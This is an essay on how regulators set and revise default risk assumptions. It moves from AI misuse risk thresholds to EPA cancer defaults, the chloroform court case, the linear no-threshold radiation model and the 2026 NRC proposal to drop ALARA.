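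For AI, the baseline is harder to settle. If each company counts only the danger its model adds to what rivals' models already make possible, each may find that its own model adds very little, even if the models together add a great deal. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits. That seems right, since a company that chooses its own cut-off for cyberattacks imposes much of the risk on others, unlike a patient choosing a personal cut-off for statins, who bears most of the consequences.

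The scheme needs estimates of how many people want to cause harm and how capable they are, how much a model would help them, how well society could defend itself, and how much damage would follow. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues called risk estimates for AI "highly unreliable". There were few incidents to learn from, and the information was split between companies, which knew their models, and governments, which knew more about attackers.

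Public evidence from 2026 suggests that at least one of these estimates is still missing for biological weapons. Neither Anthropic's laboratory trial nor the randomised trial with novices settled how much models help, and how many people would misuse them is probably harder to study. Governments may have better unpublished figures.

For this reason Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a release. They also warn that strict risk limits would tempt companies to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors each estimate a single step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the total to fall below the limit.

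Rough estimates are worth publishing, with wide ranges, even while they are too weak to decide a release. The figures in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would move the cut-off by more than the difference between eight hours and sixteen, and multiplying them can make the result look more precise than it is. But a company that simply picks eight hours is also relying on guesses about attackers and damage, and outsiders can't see or correct those guesses.

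Doctors could check a proposed cut-off for prescribing statins against trial patients whom treatment had clearly helped. The judgements people share about AI are too weak to test a cut-off in this way. Almost everyone agrees that a spelling checker needs no special safeguards and that a model able to design a pandemic virus for any user needs very strict ones, but a cut-off of four, eight or sixteen hours fits both judgements equally well.

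## Default assumptions and the conditions for departing from them

Doctors can check a cut-off for statins against trials, but regulators of chemicals and radiation usually have none to consult. They may know only that a chemical causes tumours in rats at doses thousands of times higher than anyone gets from tap water. To decide how much to allow in the water, they have to assume something about low doses. If companies can talk them out of the assumption too easily, it protects nobody, but if no evidence can change it, regulators may enforce a mistake for years. American agencies have tried to avoid both outcomes by using default assumptions where evidence is incomplete and stating the conditions for departing from them.

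### Writing the assumptions down

Congress asked for advice on assessing risks after critics attacked federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The council's committee thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising the agencies would not fix. The committee distinguished risk assessment, in which scientists estimate how much harm a substance does, from risk management, in which officials decide what to do about it.

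The committee knew that this separation could not be complete. To estimate cancers in people at low doses from tumours in rats at high doses, an assessor has to choose how to scale from rats to humans and which curve to use to extend the results to low doses. Several choices may fit the data equally well, so picking one is partly a matter of policy. The committee wanted agencies to pick openly, once, for all chemicals. An agency that chose a curve separately for each chemical could choose the one that gave a politically convenient answer. The committee called the general choice a default option, meaning whatever seems "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

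The National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the Red Book, describes one attempt to make such choices binding. In 1980 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule that settled almost every question about identifying carcinogens and allowed little deviation. Staff wanted to stop arguing the same points for every chemical. Three years later, the agency had published no assessments based on the rule, partly because of its rigidity and partly because the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about benzene, that the agency must first show a significant risk. The Environmental Protection Agency had done better in 1976 with guidelines that filled less than a page and were not legally binding. Most interested parties accepted them, though they were too general to settle much.

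### When to depart from a default

By 1986 the EPA had fuller guidelines, under which its staff would assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose at low doses unless they had adequate information to the contrary. On this assumption, cutting the dose to a thousandth cuts the risk to a thousandth. Anyone who thought a chemical was harmless below some level had to persuade the agency. The EU's presumption about training computation similarly puts the burden of proof on AI developers.

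A second committee reviewed this practice in 1994. Part of its report, the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, supports using defaults but criticises the EPA for never clearly stating what evidence would justify departing from them. Without such criteria, officials could set a default aside whenever it suited them, but if they applied criteria too rigidly, the guidelines could "ossify into inflexible rules".

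The linear default was already doubtful for some chemicals. Many rats that breathed formaldehyde at 14.3 parts per million developed nasal tumours. A straight line drawn down from that result predicts 37 tumours at 5.6 parts per million and 15 at 2 parts per million, but researchers found two at the higher of these concentrations and none at the lower.

The EPA relied on its Science Advisory Board, a body of outside experts, rather than on written criteria to judge whether scientists agreed on a departure. Unleaded petrol and several industrial chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats but not in females. Researchers traced these tumours to a protein that male rats produce and that humans don't have in detectable amounts. In 1991 the EPA agreed, with the board's endorsement, to disregard the tumours, but only for chemicals that met every condition on a list. The board was less convinced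 about trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes liver tumours in mice. It called the proposed explanation for why people would be less sensitive than mice "plausible but unproven", so the EPA kept the default.

In 1988 the EPA proposed to revise its estimate for dioxin. The board agreed that the linear model had weaknesses but found no scientific basis for a new figure. It added that the EPA might still choose a different figure "for policy reasons", so officials who wanted to tolerate more dioxin would have to defend that as a policy choice rather than a scientific finding.

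In the cases the National Academies committee described, the EPA's estimate of the risk fell each time the agency departed from a default. This may be partly because the defaults were already cautious. But researchers had studied the rat protein so thoroughly because several of the chemicals were economically important. A company with a valuable product has good reason to pay for research that might lift a restriction, while few people have both the money and the motive to show that a default is too lenient. New research on how the body breaks down methylene chloride, another solvent, led the EPA to cut its estimate of the risk by almost 90%. At least one analysis suggested that the same research should have led a cautious agency to raise its estimate, because the new model's inputs were so uncertain.

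The committee could not agree on criteria of its own. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued that defaults should be both scientifically plausible and cautious. Two other members, Roger McClellan and Warner North, wanted assessments to reflect current scientific understanding. If experts think it 60% likely that a chemical has a safe threshold, an agency that always uses the most likely hypothesis would drop the linear default, whereas one that mainly wants to avoid underestimating risk would keep it. The profession was still divided four years later, according to Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*.

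The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) recommended that the EPA replace a default only with an alternative that is "clearly superior". People can still disagree about what counts as "clearly". As with any cut-off, how sure an agency needs to be should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The report also recommended that the EPA write down the defaults it was using without saying so. For example, if nobody has tested a chemical, assessors may leave it out of their calculations, which amounts to assuming that it is harmless.

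### The chloroform case

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but also produces small amounts of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA sets a goal for each contaminant at a level that should harm nobody, with a margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible. Under the linear default, any amount of a carcinogen carries some risk, so the goal has to be zero. In 1994 the EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data suggesting a safe threshold.

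By March 1998 the EPA had such data. A panel of experts had concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain dose. Chloroform seems to cause cancer by killing cells, which the body then replaces, and not by damaging DNA directly, so a dose too low to kill cells should cause no cancer. The EPA agreed and calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion, with a thousandfold margin for error, then halved it to 300 to protect the liver from other damage. Yet in December it issued a final goal of zero, while stating that the science behind the threshold approach was "well founded".

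Chemical manufacturers sued, pointing out that the Act requires the agency to use the "best available" science. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Williams (2000), in *Chlorine Chemistry Council and Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected each of the EPA's defences:

| EPA's defence | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| A goal above zero would be a major change and set a precedent | The result would change but the policy would not, since the EPA's guidelines already said when to drop the linear assumption |
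| The Science Advisory Board had not finished its review before the legal deadline | Later evidence might always contradict a finding, so the agency must use what is available now |
| Water might account for only 20% of people's exposure, not 80%, which would lower the goal to 70 | That is a reason to choose 70 instead of 300, but not to choose zero |
| The goal has no practical effect, because the enforceable limit stays the same | The EPA had set clean-up targets for chloroform as low as 6 parts per billion by assuming that every dose is risky |
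| Zero was only an interim decision | The Act covers interim decisions too |

The board's draft report appeared on the day of the oral argument and supported a threshold. The EPA stopped defending its goal, and the court struck it down in March 2000. The EPA then removed the goal from the regulations, and in 2006 it set a new one of 70 parts per billion.

The manufacturers argued only that the EPA's own conditions for dropping the linear default had been met, and they could quote the agency's published findings to prove it. If officials had left the question open, the court would have had much less to enforce, so the ruling gives an agency some reason to avoid writing down its doubts about a default.

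Three years later, in *City of Waukesha v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the linear assumption for radium and uranium in drinking water. The judges had evidence on both sides, but this time the EPA still maintained that the default was right. The court would overturn the agency's choice of model only if the model bore no rational relationship to the data.

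### The linear no-threshold model

Radium and uranium give off radiation, and regulators around the world estimate the danger of low doses of radiation with the linear no-threshold model:

ΔR = αD

Here D is the dose, ΔR is the added risk of cancer, and α is a constant. Doubling the dose doubles the added risk, and any dose above zero adds some risk.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants and most civilian uses of radioactive material, and measures doses in rem, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports the NRC's estimate that someone who receives 0.025 rem a year for 70 years, or 1.75 rem in all, has an added risk of fatal cancer of about 0.09%. That makes α about 0.05% per rem. At that rate, the annual limit of 5 rem for workers adds a risk of about 0.25%, and the annual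 limit of 0.1 rem for members of the public adds about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

People disagree mostly about the shape of the curve at low doses. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone accepts that 100 rem adds 5%:

| Dose | Linear | Proportional to the square of the dose | Threshold at 10 rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rem | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 rem | 0.5% | 0.05% | None |
| 1 rem | 0.05% | 0.0005% | None |

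Counting cancers is a very hard way to find out which column is right. If about 20% of people die of cancer anyway, researchers comparing exposed and unexposed groups would need about 51,000 people in each for the expected difference at 10 rem to be twice its standard error. At 1 rem the difference is a tenth as large, so they would need a hundred times as many people, or about 5 million in each group. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that at doses below a few tenths of a rem, it becomes far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

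The city, trade associations and advocacy group that brought the Waukesha case relied on studies of early twentieth-century workers who painted watch dials with radium and sharpened their brushes in their mouths. Their bone cancers fit a curve in which risk depends on the square of the dose, which would make low doses almost harmless. The EPA acknowledged the fit but thought the data unreliable, because nobody knew how much radium the painters had swallowed and too few of them had received low doses to show a small risk, "giving the illusion of a threshold".

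The EPA preferred data on survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, a large population with fairly well-established doses and decades of medical follow-up. For most cancers, the survivors' risk rises in a straight line with dose at intermediate and high doses. Laboratory studies also show that a single track of radiation through a cell's nucleus can damage DNA in ways the cell fails to repair properly, which suggests that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Critics replied that the survivors' exposure was mostly from outside the body and not only to radium. This is a fair objection to using the bomb data for drinking water, but it doesn't show that a threshold exists.

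Nuclear News reports that two newer studies of large numbers of radiation workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, have so far found a linear association between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. But biologists have found mechanisms that could make the relationship nonlinear, such as ways in which cells may adapt to small doses. Nobody has established a threshold, but the studies can't rule one out at doses as low as the public limit. The linear model is well supported for cumulative doses of several rem. For 0.1 rem it is still an assumption, though a better one than its rivals.

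### A duty built on the model

Since 1971 American regulators have also told licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already far below the legal limits. The linear model implies that any reduction in dose reduces risk, and ALARA adds that licensees should make the reduction if the cost is reasonable. If there were a known threshold below which radiation did no harm, spending money to push doses further below it would achieve nothing.

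The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. Suppose a shield costs $20,000. If it spares ten workers 0.5 rem each, it saves 5 person-rem, worth $26,000, and the plant should install it. If it spares them only 0.3 rem each, the saving is worth $15,600 and the plant can do without it. If α, the added risk of death, is 0.05% per rem, $5,200 per person-rem comes to about $10 million per death avoided.

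According to the NRC, many people have come to take the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" to mean "as low as possible", and to expect plants to use any available method of reducing doses, however little it achieves. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, also says this has happened. If they are right, the word "reasonably" has lost much of its effect, and a low dose has become a standard of good conduct whether or not achieving it was worth the money.

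### Keeping the model and dropping the duty

In 2015, petitioners asked the NRC to stop using the linear model as the main basis for its standards and to remove ALARA. The NRC refused in 2021. It found no compelling evidence that low doses are beneficial, and it said that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and to consider "determinate" limits instead. The order said that both lacked a "sound scientific basis" and led to irrational results, such as making nuclear plants protect people from doses below natural levels. That comparison doesn't refute the linear model, because if risk is proportional to dose, an extra 0.1 rem adds the same risk however much natural radiation a person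 already receives. Preventing that extra dose may still be a poor use of money.

The Department of Energy rewrote its own regulations that year without a public rulemaking. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026, and it departed from the order's apparent aim. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the NRC kept the linear model as "the most appropriate model" for radiation protection because regulators had no agreed alternative ready to use. The NRC also proposed to abolish the duty.

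| | Existing rules | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Model of low doses | Linear, no threshold | The same |
| Workers' annual limit | 5 rem, with a special process for exceptions | 5 rem, with an easier process allowing up to 10 rem in a year and 25 rem over five years |
| Workers' doses below the limit | As low as reasonably achievable; training above 0.1 rem and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem | Training and monitoring at the same levels, with stricter measures as doses approach the limit |
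| Public annual limit | 0.1 rem, or up to 0.5 rem on request | 0.1 rem, or more on request, without the cap of 0.5 rem |
| Constraint on radioactive emissions | 0.01 rem a year | 0.025 rem a year |

In *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the lawyers Kriha, Hill and Craddock think that keeping the model makes the rule more likely to survive a legal challenge. The NRC finished a long review in 2021, and little new evidence has appeared since. If the agency had suddenly contradicted its own findings, it might have lost in court, as the EPA did over chloroform.

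The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says it is only "removing the ambiguity". He expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks clearer requirements will help companies design and build small ones faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that he approves of ALARA at its core but that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. He found the proposal generally consistent with current science, though it left out key studies that support the linear model.

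In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes the decision to keep the model but argues that the duty follows from it. If no dose is safe, the group says, dropping the duty exposes people to more risk to save the industry money. But the model alone doesn't establish the duty, because somebody still has to decide how much to spend on avoiding a very small risk. The group is right, though, that no scientific discovery prompted the change.

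The savings are also small. The NRC expects the changes to save about $10.5 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. At $5,200 per person-rem, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year, or only 0.02 rem each for 100,000 workers, would cancel out the savings. Bahadori adds that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose even slightly.

The NRC considered explaining more clearly that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, but decided that this would probably fail. It doesn't seem to have needed a new principle, because it already had a price per person-rem. It could have kept the general duty to take reasonable measures and told inspectors not to demand any that cost more than that price. The proposal instead removes the duty, but lets licensees use cost-benefit analysis to show that a measure isn't worthwhile.

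The NRC also confuses the estimate with the policy in some of its reasoning. According to Nuclear News, the proposal refers, without citing a source, to evidence that cells adapt to low doses in ways that would reduce harm. If that evidence is good enough, the NRC should lower its estimate of the risk; otherwise, the evidence is a weak reason to relax the rules.

The public could comment until 31 August. A few days before that, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the change as a proposal. The regulator appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, although the president's order set an 18-month deadline that passed in November.

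### Which safeguards worked

These cases test several ways of keeping a default open to revision, some much better than others.

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Where it was missing or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| A named default | Manufacturers and judges knew exactly what the EPA was assuming about chloroform | Assessors could treat untested chemicals as harmless without saying so |
| Stated grounds for departure | The EPA's own guidelines said when to drop the linear assumption | The duty to keep radiation doses low had no stated conditions for ending it |
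| A burden of proof | The EPA kept its estimate for trichloroethylene while the evidence was incomplete | Industry could pay for evidence that a default was too strict, but few could pay to show it was too lenient |
| A review date | A legal deadline made the EPA decide on chloroform | The NRC took six years to answer the 2015 petitions |
| An independent reviewer | The Science Advisory Board turned down the EPA's own revision for dioxin | The EPA used the board's unfinished review as a reason to keep a goal it no longer believed |

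The evidence best supports stating the grounds for departure in advance, provided an outsider can enforce them. The EPA had written sensible conditions but ignored them when they led to an awkward conclusion. The conditions would have made little difference without a law requiring the best available science and a court willing to apply it.

Independent review also worked well. The board accepted one departure that industry wanted and refused another, and it was willing to contradict the agency it advised. The delay over chloroform suggests that it would help to state in advance whether the default still applies during a review. The court ruled that an agency must act on its latest finding in the meantime. An institution that feared underestimating a danger might prefer to keep the default during a review, but only until a fixed date.

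The NRC had much less outside scrutiny while it was writing its proposal. When state radiation officials sent comments in January 2026, Nieh (2026) replied that the rulemaking was "currently nonpublic" and invited them to comment once a draft appeared. The public record of the 2021 decision may have partly substituted for outside review, since the NRC would have had to explain why it no longer agreed with its own analysis.

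The argument for review dates rests mostly on what happened without them. In 1994 the EPA still hadn't finished a trichloroethylene assessment it had drafted in 1987, and it hadn't revised its cadmium assessment since 1985, although its advisers had pointed out many weaknesses. None of these cases involved a default that an agency reviewed on a regular schedule. The chloroform deadline led to a timely but bad decision.

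In the radiation case, the safeguards protected the model much better than they protected the duty. To replace the model, the NRC would have needed a better-supported alternative, and it admitted that it had none. Dropping the duty had no comparable requirement, because nobody had written down what would count as a good reason to drop it. Officials may legitimately decide to tolerate more risk, but they should say how much. The NRC did this for radioactive emissions, estimating that the looser constraint would raise the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04% to 0.09%. People who accept the linear model can use those figures to argue that the increase is too large, while its critics can see how much of that argument depends on the model.
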